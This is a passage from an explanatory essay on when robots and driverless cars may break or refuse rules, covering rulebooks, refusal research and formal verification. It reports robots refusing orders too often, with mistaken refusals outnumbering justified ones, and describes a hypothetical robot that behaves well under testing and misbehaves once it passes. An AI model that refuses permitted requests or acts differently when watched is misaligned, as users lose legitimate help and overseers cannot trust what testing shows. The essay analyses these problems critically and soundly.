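These cases don't show whether driverless cars break the law more often than people do. When he announced the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's record by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If the comparison is fair, that is good evidence of safety, but it doesn't measure compliance, because a car can repeatedly pass school buses illegally without hitting a child, or obey every rule and still be in a crash.

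Calculating a violation rate requires knowing how many chances the cars had to break the rule. Waymo's 19 passings of stopped school buses in Austin that term would be about one in a hundred if its cars met 2,000 such buses, or one in a thousand if they met 20,000. For a fair comparison, human drivers' rate must be measured in the same way, such as with cameras on the buses, because police notice only a small share of drivers' violations. The Tesla inquiry has the same problem, since 58 incidents among nearly three million vehicles could mean that violations are rare or only that they are rarely reported. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove each month with the system on, which is the right place to start.

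There is less evidence about newer services. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's own driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage. Even if the videos are accurate, a car might speed in a school zone because it missed the sign, its map was out of date or its planner gave the limit too little weight. Great Britain's standard of an acceptably low risk of infractions will be hard to apply until somebody systematically measures infractions and their causes.

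### Two rescues at once

Traffic law mostly forbids things, and a stopped car can usually obey a prohibition by staying put. But a robot that does nothing breaks a duty to act. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues tested such a duty in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014). They wanted to see whether a robot could predict the results of its own actions and choose between them, and had not planned the experiment as a study of dilemmas.

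The experiment used e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. One, named A after Asimov, ran a "consequence engine". Twice a second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves and scored the danger to A and any other robot nearby. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole in the floor, a virtual square 60 centimetres across.

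The paper illustrates the scoring with a simple case in which a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four moves open to it. Zero means safe and 10 means fatal:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a slow collision to keep the human out of the hole. This resembles the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law.

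When A had only itself to protect, it avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and blocked H, turning it aside in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and started H and H2 at the same distance from the hole, both pointed towards it. A saved at least one of them in about 58 percent of 33 runs and both in 9 percent, which works out to neither in 14 runs, one in 16 and both in 3.

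Extending the scores to two people shows why. Suppose that going left lowers H's danger score to 4 and leaves H2's at 10, while going right leaves H's at 10 and lowers H2's to 4. Under the rule, the robot must choose the outcome least dangerous to the humans, but the two outcomes are equally dangerous. The real robot's software raised the score of any move that brought A closer to a robot in danger, and added the scores together when two were in danger. A therefore favoured neither robot and tried to rescue both at once. It also chose again every half-second, with no memory of its previous choice, so nothing committed it to a rescue it had begun. Once both robots were out of reach, A turned round and drove on to its goal.

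Chance saved the others, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment. A's software sometimes detected danger to one of them slightly earlier, and A went to help that one. If it finished quickly enough, it could go back for the other. More precise starting conditions would probably have produced more failures.

The experiment was a small proof of principle. A laptop ran the simulations, a tracking system in the room supplied every robot's position, and the hole existed only in software. Winfield (2014) wrote on his blog that he did not claim the robot was ethical in any sense that an ethicist might accept. But even a far more capable robot could hesitate in the same way if it had the same rule and no way to settle a tie.

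The fault was again in A's planning rather than its duty, which makes A different from Asimov's Speedy, a robot paralysed by its own laws. A could rarely reach both robots in time, so in most runs it could not fulfil the duty completely. But the duty gave A no reason to save neither, and either rescue would have come closer to fulfilling it than hesitating did. If A had picked one robot at random and stuck with it, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run, as it did when there was only one to save. Ranking the two rescues would also break the tie, provided that the ranking did not change again while A was on its way.

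## When a robot may break or refuse a rule

A better planner would have helped Winfield's robot but not the car on Gerdes's street, which already has accurate information and whose only lawful option is to wait. For the car to cross the double line, someone must specify when it may. That permission must be narrow, or the car's compliance can no longer be guaranteed.

Engineers have tried to specify when a robot may break a rule by borrowing an excuse that courts already accept from human drivers, and by ranking rules so that the robot can break a less important one to follow a more important one. Robots that take spoken orders raise a similar problem, since they should usually obey people, but not always.

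### The driver's excuse

Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that his work with the company began with the question of whether this policy covers automated driving, and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic law. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, a group that includes Gerdes, answer with four principles:

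- Principle 0: The car keeps a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: The car sets a traffic rule aside when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would do more harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anybody else.
- Principle 2A: Where a traffic rule is explicit and Principle 1 does not apply, the car obeys.
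- Principle 2B: Where a rule needs interpretation, the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps it or others moving, provided that the risk is not unreasonable.

The exception in Principle 1 follows the legal defence of necessity. A defendant who pleads necessity admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, which the group cites, the defendant must have faced a real and imminent danger of significant harm, must not have intentionally caused that danger, and must have had no other reasonable way to avoid it. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done.

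A car has to apply this test before it steers, so D'Amato and colleagues translate it into distances. The collision envelope is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. The duty-of-care envelope is larger, and marks the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as careful at the current speed and on the current surface. When the planner predicts that something will enter the collision envelope, it looks for a path in this order:

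1. One that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps a careful distance from everybody.
2. One that avoids the collision and obeys the code, but passes too close to whoever created the danger.
3. One that breaks the code, provided that it passes too close to nobody else and ends with the car back within the code or safely stopped.
4. Failing all of these, the hardest braking and steering available, still without drawing anyone else in.

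Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. The car crosses the line if the oncoming lane is empty. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. It owes care to the people in the other vehicle whatever the pedestrian has done, so it does not compare their likely injuries with the pedestrian's.

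This exception covers only imminent collisions, so it is narrower than the defence it comes from. One of the cases the group cites, *People v. Morris*, involved reckless driving on the way to a hospital, and the judge remarked that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A car that follows the four principles would keep to the speed limit even with a dying passenger. That may be the right policy for a machine that cannot tell a heart attack from a passenger in a hurry, but it denies the car an excuse that a human driver would have.

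No collision is imminent on Gerdes's street either. A stationary car is arguably at risk of being hit from behind, but that risk is not imminent until a particular driver is about to hit it. The car's options therefore depend on the wording of the ban. If the code lets drivers enter the oncoming lane to avoid a hazard or obstruction, Principle 2B allows the car to treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. If the code forbids crossing a double line and makes no exceptions, Principle 2A applies and the car waits.

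The principles that Gerdes helped write can therefore leave the car in his own example stuck. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility, and they advise developers to go to the regulator if they think a rule holds up traffic without making anyone safer. They have a good reason for this. If automated cars obey the traffic code, legislators can change how the cars behave by changing the code, which works much less reliably with human drivers. But until the regulator acts, the passengers and everyone queuing behind them have to wait.

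### Rules in order of rank

Ranked rules can settle conflicts that involve no emergency. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, used them. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, with zero for compliance and higher scores for worse violations. For example, a speed limit rule can count the seconds that the car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

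A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranking rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Outcome x may do worse than outcome y on one rule only if it does better on a more important rule. The designers may leave some rules unranked against each other, and the manufacturer can then choose freely between some outcomes.

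If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, the car crosses the line to avoid hitting an obstacle, much as it would under Principle 1. But under a ranking, the car breaks a lower rule whenever doing so improves compliance with a higher one even slightly, whether or not the violation is necessary.

Censi and colleagues tested two rankings of driving rules in a car's planner, with a stationary vehicle blocking the car's way. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the order reversed, the path stayed inside the lane and passed closer to the vehicle. In both versions, whoever ranked the rules had already decided that the car should go around rather than wait, by putting the rule against staying blocked above the others.

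### A parked van in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the car's choice depends on the order of its rules. A van blocks the car's lane, and the van's driver will be away for an hour. The oncoming lane is clear. The car can wait, squeeze past or swing wide. Under its rules, it scores each option on the risk of a collision, how far its clearance falls short of one metre, how far it crosses the double line, and the delay.

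| Manoeuvre | Collision risk (chances in a million) | Clearance (metres short) | Line crossing (metres over) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Squeeze past | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Swing wide | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 6 |

If collision risk ranks first, the car waits, whatever the order of the other rules. Waiting lowers the chance of a collision by one in five million compared with swinging wide, and under a strict ranking that difference outweighs any delay.

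*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. The score becomes max(risk − threshold, 0), so a risk below the threshold counts as no violation and the choice can depend on the lower rules. With a threshold of one in a million, all three manoeuvres score zero for collision risk.

Now suppose that the remaining order is clearance, line crossing, delay. The car rejects squeezing past because that leaves too little clearance. It then chooses waiting over swinging wide because waiting does not cross the line, so it never compares the delays. If the owner had abandoned the van for good, the car would still make the same choice and wait for ever, just as it does under the temporal-logic formula that bans crossing.

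If avoiding delay instead ranks above not crossing the line, the car goes around the van and saves almost an hour, which seems sensible. But if the van's driver is already back at the wheel and will leave in seven seconds, the car will still cross the double line, because going around takes six seconds and so saves one.

A waiting-time threshold gives better results in both cases. The designer splits delay into two rules, ranking delay beyond 60 seconds above line crossing and ordinary delay below it. When the van is about to leave, neither waiting nor passing delays the car by more than 60 seconds, so the rule against crossing the line takes priority and the car waits. When the van will stay for an hour, waiting would exceed the limit by 3,540 seconds, so the car crosses the line to pass.

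However, this rule depends on how long the van will stay. If the car predicts an hour, it will cross as soon as it arrives, and the prediction may be wrong. If its makers distrust such predictions and count only the time it has already waited, it will spend a minute behind every delivery van, even when the driver has clearly gone for lunch. The original problem also returns after that minute. If the driver comes back just then and needs seven seconds to leave, the total delay is 67 seconds if the car waits and 66 if it swings wide, so it again crosses to save a second. A further rule could require a minimum saving, but somebody would have to choose that number too.

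Adding up the scores avoids these sudden switches. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) calls briefly crossing a lane boundary to pass a stopped obstacle a routine conflict. Its controller sorts rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gives each tier a far heavier penalty than the one below. Suppose, with simplified and invented weights, that each metre over the line adds 1,000 penalty points and each second of delay adds one. The car then crosses the line by a metre if doing so saves more than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The weights therefore set a waiting-time threshold without anyone having to specify it.

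The disadvantage is that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one, even a safety violation. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the controller as formally safe. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller did about as well overall as the recorded human drivers on safety and traffic rules, although its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. It replans ten times a second and logs how far it relaxed each rule, so an investigator could at least find out which rules it had relaxed in favor of which others.

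### Who sets the order and the threshold

NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They argue that national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion, instead of leaving them to engineers, and that manufacturers could decide the rest.

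No legislature could compare every possible priority order for a robot's rules. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) count more than 10³⁵ orders for just 19 driving rules, so they sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. They tested one such ranking on pairs of driving manoeuvres that people had already compared. The ranking agreed with the overall human preference about 81 percent of the time, nearly as often as a typical individual did (about 84 percent).

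Their dataset did not let Chang and colleagues include progress or passenger comfort, so the result does not show whether people would rank progress above obeying the line on Gerdes's street. They also found that the best order varies with the situation, and suggest that for an ambulance on duty, progress might rank above the rules about which side of the road to use.

The thresholds matter as much as the order of the rules. In an example from Wongpiromsarn, a car approaches people on a pavement, one of whom might step into the road. The car can carry on, slow gently, brake to a stop, or move a metre out of its lane. Slowing gently makes people more likely to step out, because they take it as an invitation to cross. The order of the rules stays fixed, but the car's choice changes with the thresholds. If the designer accepts a collision probability of one in a thousand, the car carries on.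 Under a stricter limit, it moves over if the designer tolerates a metre's departure from the lane, and brakes otherwise.

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could specify the rulebook and the designer could add the risk measures and thresholds. This would leave much of the real decision to the manufacturer. Tesla, for instance, chose the top speed for its rolling stops itself. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) also uses "rule" for both legal constraints and user preferences, so a company could rank its passengers' convenience above a traffic law without changing the method.

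A public authority should probably set any order or threshold that affects people outside the car, while the maker decides how gently the car brakes for its passengers' comfort. If the authority approves a 60-second limit and has the power to amend the traffic code, a car that crosses after 60 seconds breaks no law, because the limit is a legal exception. The car could then get past without the human supervisor whom German law provides for such cases, but only in situations the authority foresaw.

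### Robots that say no

Unlike a traffic rule, an order often comes from someone who is present and can change it. It can still have bad results if a robot follows it to the letter. In an article for The Conversation, Matthias Scheutz's robotics laboratory gives the example of a kitchen robot that is standing behind a chef when someone tells it to pick up a knife and walk forward. Each instruction is harmless by itself, but a robot that carries out both may stab the chef.

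In 2015 Scheutz and Gordon Briggs proposed that a robot should put an order through five tests before accepting it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* summarises them as follows:

1. Does the robot know how to do it?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to?
5. Would doing it violate any norm?

In one of their demonstrations, a small robot on a table refused to walk forward because it detected the table's edge. When a person promised to catch it, the robot walked. The promise was honest, but the robot had no evidence for it beyond the person's word. The laboratory's article describes a harder case, in which a child pretends to play catch with the robot in front of an open window, then ducks so that the ball flies out. To refuse that throw, the robot has to work out what the child intends as well as where the ball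 will go.

A general rule lets the laboratory's robot decline any action that could possibly cause harm. Almost any action could, so this rule by itself would let the robot refuse nearly everything. The robot's usefulness depends on how well it estimates consequences, and the laboratory admits that its programs are far from handling examples like these.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* also covers what happens after a refusal. The robot must give its reasons, and the user can sometimes overrule it:

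| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| It endangers the user | A guide robot will not lead its blind owner in front of a car | Yes |
| It endangers others | An industrial robot protects nearby workers | No |
| It endangers the robot | A passenger orders a taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
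| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | A user wants phishing emails, or a passenger wants an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| It is inefficient | Another robot is already due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

A user who overrules the robot must have the authority to do so and must accept liability for the result. This keeps responsibility with a person, as Bryson wanted, but some entries are hard to accept. Elsewhere the paper lists the guide robot among cases where the user should have no choice, which contradicts the general answer for danger to the user. And when a user orders phishing emails, accepting liability does not help the people who lose their savings. O'Keefe and colleagues' law-following AI would refuse that order regardless of who gave it.

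The illegal U-turn fits two rows of the table, as does crossing the double line. The passenger may overrule the robot if the maneuver is merely illegal, but not if it endangers other drivers, and most traffic rules exist because breaking them can endanger somebody. The passenger can therefore overrule the robot only when the robot has decided that nobody else is at risk.

That decision requires the robot to reason about commands and tell which to reject, an ability the paper explicitly assumes. It also assumes that the robot can understand and carry out commands and accept an override through a chain of command. Engineers can build the chain of command with existing methods, but sceptics doubt that a robot can tell which commands to reject. The paper sketches three ways to provide this ability. A fixed list of orders to refuse is simple but not robust. A robot can instead run a series of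 checks when a threshold is crossed, for example when its battery is low or it might breach a norm, or it can learn from experience which orders need these checks.

### When the robot misjudges the exception

A robot that can recognise exceptions to a rule can also miss real ones or see them where there are none. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* concedes that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong, and recent tests suggest they are wrong fairly often.

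Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave vision-language models pictures of real rooms and 6,069 orders that a robot should not simply carry out. Some orders were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, and others were ambiguous, such as moving "the wooden block" when there were several. The best model held back on 39 percent of the orders, and a model built to plan robots' actions held back on 16.5 percent. When an order was ambiguous, the models nearly always guessed. More reasoning made one family of models less likely to hold back, perhaps because it helped them think of workarounds.

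A prompt with examples that told the robotics model when to hold back raised the rate at which it did so to 93.6 percent on a sample of 1,000 orders. A robot that refused every order would have scored 100 percent, so the score alone doesn't show that the prompt solved the problem. Yeke and colleagues also left out harmful orders, where refusal matters most.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) measured both kinds of error in a simulation. A robot that always obeyed caused a safety violation in 70.2 percent of cases where the order was risky. One that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold did so in 25.8 percent. A trained robot reached 0.5 percent, but it refused almost twice as often as the threshold robot, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified. When the researchers changed the simulated users and conditions, the trained robots' violation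 rate rose from under 2 percent to between 8 and 11 percent, and they refused more often.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people to rate robots' responses to risky requests. On a seven-point trust scale, participants gave refusals about 6 and unsafe obedience less than 3. But every request was clearly dangerous, so the ratings do not show how people would feel about a robot that refused a request for no good reason.

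Mistaken refusals can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a household robot receives 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. It correctly refuses 9 of the dangerous orders and wrongly refuses one in twenty of the others, or about 50. An owner who finds that about five out of six refusals are mistaken will soon overrule the robot out of habit, even when it is right.

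Robots may still need exceptions, because a robot that obeys every rule and order to the letter also gets cases wrong, though its makers can more easily predict which ones. But the risk of error suggests that designers should prefer exceptions that do little damage when the robot applies them by mistake. If a car mistakenly detects a pedestrian and swerves across a double line into an empty lane, it mostly just frightens its passengers. To cause a crash, the car would usually also have to fail to detect an oncoming vehicle, although low sun in the cameras might cause both errors. Tesla's rolling stop was riskier because failing to detect one cyclist could be enough to cause a crash.

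Passing the parked car is somewhere in between. A single error about oncoming traffic could cause a head-on crash, but the autonomous car is stopped and can check the lane for as long as necessary before it moves. A household robot that wrongly refuses to carry a knife past the chef usually delays somebody by a minute, so it is acceptable for it to refuse too often. This is not acceptable for a nurse robot, because a patient may be harmed while it does nothing.

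## Whether a robot's compliance can be proved

A road test can show that a car handled a thousand parked vans correctly, but not what it will do at the next one. A guarantee requires a proof that covers every case the robot could meet. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property. Engineers already use it for some railway and aircraft software.

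Theorists have shown that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will follow the rules, and some of them conclude that nobody can verify the legal or ethical behaviour of robots in general. Their theorems concern a method that must work for every possible robot, but a manufacturer only needs a proof about its own robots.

### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program concern its text, such as how many lines it has, and a computer can check these by reading it. Others concern its behaviour, such as whether it will ever output a negative number. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*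 (2026) gives an example of a question outside the theorem, whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which can be answered by counting them.

The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, loops forever if the checker answers "it stops", and stops if the checker answers "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker exists.

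Some programs are still easy to judge. One that only prints "hello" obviously stops. A checker may be right about a million programs in a row, and the theorem implies only that it will give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some others.

### The observer and the robot

Rice's theorem concerns programs that take an input, compute and stop, so it does not directly cover robots, which keep repeating a loop and responding to new inputs. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore prove counterparts of the theorem for robots that sense, plan and act. They add an observer who can read a robot's program and watch the robot for any finite time, and who wants to know whether it will always obey the law or another set of rules.

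In Theorem 1, a property is non-trivial if some robot always satisfies it but would sometimes violate it if only the instructions for its actions were changed. Legality qualifies because a law-abiding car could be reprogrammed to sometimes cross double lines.

In the proof, such a robot also runs 100 steps of an unrelated computation on each pass through its loop. It behaves lawfully while the computation continues and switches to the altered instructions if the computation ever finishes. The robot therefore always obeys the law if and only if the computation never finishes, so an observer who could always tell whether such a robot will stay lawful could solve the halting problem.

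Theorem 1 assumes a robot with unlimited memory, because the computation may need more and more of it. A computation confined to *n* bits has at most 2ⁿ configurations, so if it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never stop. An observer could in principle wait that long to find out whether it stops, though even 300 bits allow more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption in practice, and prove Theorem 2 without it.

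### The robot that does the opposite

Theorem 2 is about a robot that sends an instruction to another robot in an exceptional situation. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at a red light and a second robot can send it either "wait" or "go". Telling another robot to break the law is unlawful, so only "wait" complies. A property of interactions is non-trivial if at least one exceptional situation offers such a choice, whichever robots are involved and whatever their internal states.

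The observer now has access to both robots' programs, internal states and sensor data, and uses a checking module to determine whether the message will comply. The module may be a program or any other deterministic device. It must answer yes or no in every case, and its demands on time and memory must stay within bounds set by the size of its inputs. The proof shows that no such module can always be right:

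1. Suppose that one is.
2. Build a robot with a program called A. Before it sends a message to a robot at the red light, it copies that robot's program, provided that the program is no longer than A.
3. It then consults the module about a hypothetical case: if the sender were running the receiver's program, would its message comply?
4. If the module answers yes, A sends "go". If the module answers no, A sends "wait".
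5. Now let the receiver run A as well. The hypothetical case is then the real one, and A has consulted the module about its own message.
6. If the answer was yes, A sends "go", which is unlawful. If it was no, A sends "wait", which is lawful. The module is wrong either way.

The limit on program length keeps A's memory needs bounded. The model also requires that a message in an exceptional situation depend only on the sender's program and on the receiver's program, state and situation, so the observer and A must get the same answer. The proof doesn't use the halting problem, and the result still holds if robots have unlimited memory. If a module worked by simulation, for example, it would have to predict A's message by simulating A consulting the module, which would simulate A again, without end.

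In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) give a simpler counterpart of Rice's theorem. They treat a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of inputs and responses, and call a property non-trivial if some robots have it and some do not. The robots need a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory, on board or in the cloud.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a tester who reads the program, chooses the robot's inputs for a while and then gives a verdict. A robot can defeat this tester by behaving well during the test, then misbehaving if it passes and continuing to behave well if it fails. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, using software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The proof assumes that a tester who would fail a robot on one test would fail it on every test, which Wiedermann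 and van Leeuwen admit is quite a strong requirement.

### What the theorems leave open

A proof about one particular robot is still possible. If a car's motor controller cuts the power at 30 miles per hour, an engineer can prove from a few lines of code that the controller never applies power above that speed. Even for the contrary robot A, a different checker that runs the module and reverses its answer will be right, although it will fail on some other robot.

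The module also has to give a definite answer about every robot, whereas a licensing authority does not. The authority can refuse any robot whose maker has not supplied a proof, so the contrary robot gets no licence. Some lawful robots will also be refused, which gives makers a reason to build robots that are easy to verify. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may run, and their later paper calls for methods that make a system correct by construction. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that developers should build AI models with guarantees from the start, because no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model pursues its intended goals.

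Wiedermann and van Leeuwen go further and state that their results rule out ethical governors. That follows only if a governor is a module that predicts, for an observer, whether arbitrary robots will behave ethically. The contrary robot defeats such a module because it receives the prediction before it acts. Arkin's governor sits inside one robot and blocks any proposed action that breaks a rule. If that governor controls the radio, it blocks the robot's proposed "go" message, and the robot has no later step in which to do the opposite.

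The assumptions behind Theorem 2 make this governor's task easy. At the red light, "wait" always complies and "go" never does, so a governor could judge every message from a two-row table. It does not have to predict which message the robot will choose, which is the task the module cannot do reliably.

Real governors also need accurate facts and a lawful action to fall back on. A governor that checks one step at a time may let a car enter a junction lawfully, only for traffic to trap it there, where stopping is an offence. Avoiding this requires prediction, which can be wrong. These difficulties are reasons to doubt a particular governor, but they do not make governors impossible.

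Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also observe that their result does not apply to some rules. They argue that obedience to a law can be verified only if the law leaves no room for meaningful differences of opinion. Their examples are the rules of chess and a solution to the trolley problem, a dilemma about whom a runaway vehicle should hit, that always puts the passengers' survival first. An observer can tell which action is correct under such rules without exercising judgement.

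Clear rules alone do not make compliance provable, though. Under the paper's definition, a property is non-trivial whenever one available option complies and another does not, which can be true of clear rules too. The ban on crossing a double line is clear, but a car can still cross it. Similarly, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary chess program will ever attempt an illegal move. Chess avoids this problem if the software that runs the board rejects illegal moves, but that software is then a governor. The observation about clarity is therefore most useful as advice about governors, which can mechanically apply clear rules but not open-textured ones.

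### The engineer and the railway switch

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) approaches the same limit through four versions of the trolley problem. In the simplest, a trolley is heading for some children and the only other track has workers on it, so no choice is clearly right. In another, a guard could shoot a villainess who is about to divert a trolley towards the workers, but at that moment she is deciding to renounce evil. In a third, she is already pulling the lever, but the guard does not know that rust has jammed the switch. People and robots can go wrong in these cases because the future is open or they lack information.

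In the last version, the villainess, apparently reformed, has written the software for a new switch and hands over its source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley onto a closed track, and must otherwise release her. The code fully determines which choice is right, but no algorithm can work out the right choice for every program she might have written.

The engineer's truthful promise that the software always responds quickly does not help, because she could spread a long computation over many possible inputs. Given an input of *n* symbols, the software runs the first *n* steps of the computation and diverts the trolley only if the computation finishes within those steps. Every response is quick, but whether any input triggers the diversion depends on whether the computation ever finishes. A robot that tried longer and longer inputs would eventually catch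 every guilty engineer but would never release an innocent one.

The dilemma depends on tying her freedom to the software. A railway could let her go and still refuse to install software that lacks a proof of safety. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule for real machines, which would require the maker to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine even when no general method can find one. The researchers also want tamper-proof records of what each machine did.

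Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. They oppose lethal autonomous weapons and worry that a government could cite their theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable exception. The theorem would not support that excuse, because it shows that every algorithm fails on some programs, not that a particular failure was unavoidable.

### Checking every decision

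A model checker explores every state that a program or model can reach and tests whether a formula, usually in temporal logic, holds throughout. Suppose that a car's decision about a parked van depends on four yes-or-no inputs: whether the line is double, the lane is blocked, the oncoming lane is clear, and a supervisor has approved the manoeuvre. The checker can try all 16 combinations and confirm that the car never decides to cross a double line without approval. But each further input doubles the number of combinations, and a program that remembers earlier inputs has many more states.

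Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, keep the number manageable by checking only the part of the machine that makes high-level decisions. They write this part as an agent with beliefs, goals and plans, where a belief is just an entry in its store of information. Engineers verify the steering and motors separately, by mathematical analysis and testing. The checker then feeds the agent every combination of incoming information, realistic or not. The researchers verified properties such as these:

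| Machine | What they proved | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot | If it believes it can leave an area, it believes it has found a survivor or that the area is empty | Its sensors may miss a survivor under rubble |
| Satellite | If it believes it has left its path, it will form an intention to return | It may fail to get back |
| Unmanned aircraft | If it believes something is approaching head-on, it believes it is turning right | It may not detect the other aircraft |
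| Unmanned aircraft | If it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance | It may have misunderstood air traffic control |

Failed proofs were also useful. When the researchers could not prove that the satellite would always return to its path, they found a bug. The satellite could try to go to two places at once if a message ordered it to a new position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line. A tester might easily have missed that combination.

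All the proofs in the table concern what the machine chooses given its beliefs. One could prove, for example, that a car never decides to cross a line it believes to be double. If its camera mistakes a double line for a broken one, the car can break the law even though the proof is correct. Fisher and colleagues defend this limit on the grounds that nobody can model the real world perfectly, and that it's worth distinguishing a machine that knowingly chooses danger from one that is misinformed. They add that safety assessors can examine an agent's choices, whereas they usually just assume a pilot means well. This is a good defence of the method, but a pedestrian's safety also depends on the machine's beliefs being accurate.

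### Proving obedience to Asimov's Laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied this kind of checking to a successor of Winfield's rescuing robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used two small humanoid robots, one standing in for a person. The other simulated the results of its possible tasks and chose between them by applying Asimov's Laws in order of priority. If the "person" was heading for danger, the robot's options also included moving to places where it could block the way.

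The researchers proved, among other things, that the robot chooses a task that puts it in more danger only if the alternative would endanger the person more or take the robot much further from what a human had ordered. With two tasks to compare, the checker explored 1,192 states and took less than a minute for each law. With three tasks, they stopped it after a week.

To make the larger problem manageable, the researchers assumed that the robot could not have circular preferences, such as preferring task A to B, B to C, and C to A. The checker then took 64 to 76 hours for each law and explored about 1.7 million states. The result covers only three tasks, and the robot sometimes had five to compare in the experiments, so extending it to those cases requires a further argument.

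The researchers also needed the assumption to prove that the robot always selects a task eventually. Without it, the checker quickly found a case in which the robot selected no task because its preferences formed a circle, leaving no best option. A proof of obedience alone would not have revealed this failure, since a robot that selects nothing never selects a forbidden task. The researchers also gave an informal proof that real distances and times cannot produce such circles.

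The proof did not cover the robot's predictions. In one experiment, errors in the simulated walking times made the robot reach the "person" from the side instead of at the planned point, though it still prevented the harm. A proof about a model applies to the robot only as far as the model is accurate. An earlier attempt to verify a related system used a simple grid of 25 squares, and its probabilities differed greatly from those in experiments with real robots.

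### Monitoring during operation

A proof of compliance depends on assumptions, which a robot can check as it works. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write down their assumptions about the surroundings once, then use them to generate both the conditions for the model checker and a monitor for the robot. If something violates the assumptions, the monitor reports that the robot is operating in an unverified state. A car could respond by entering its minimal-risk condition.

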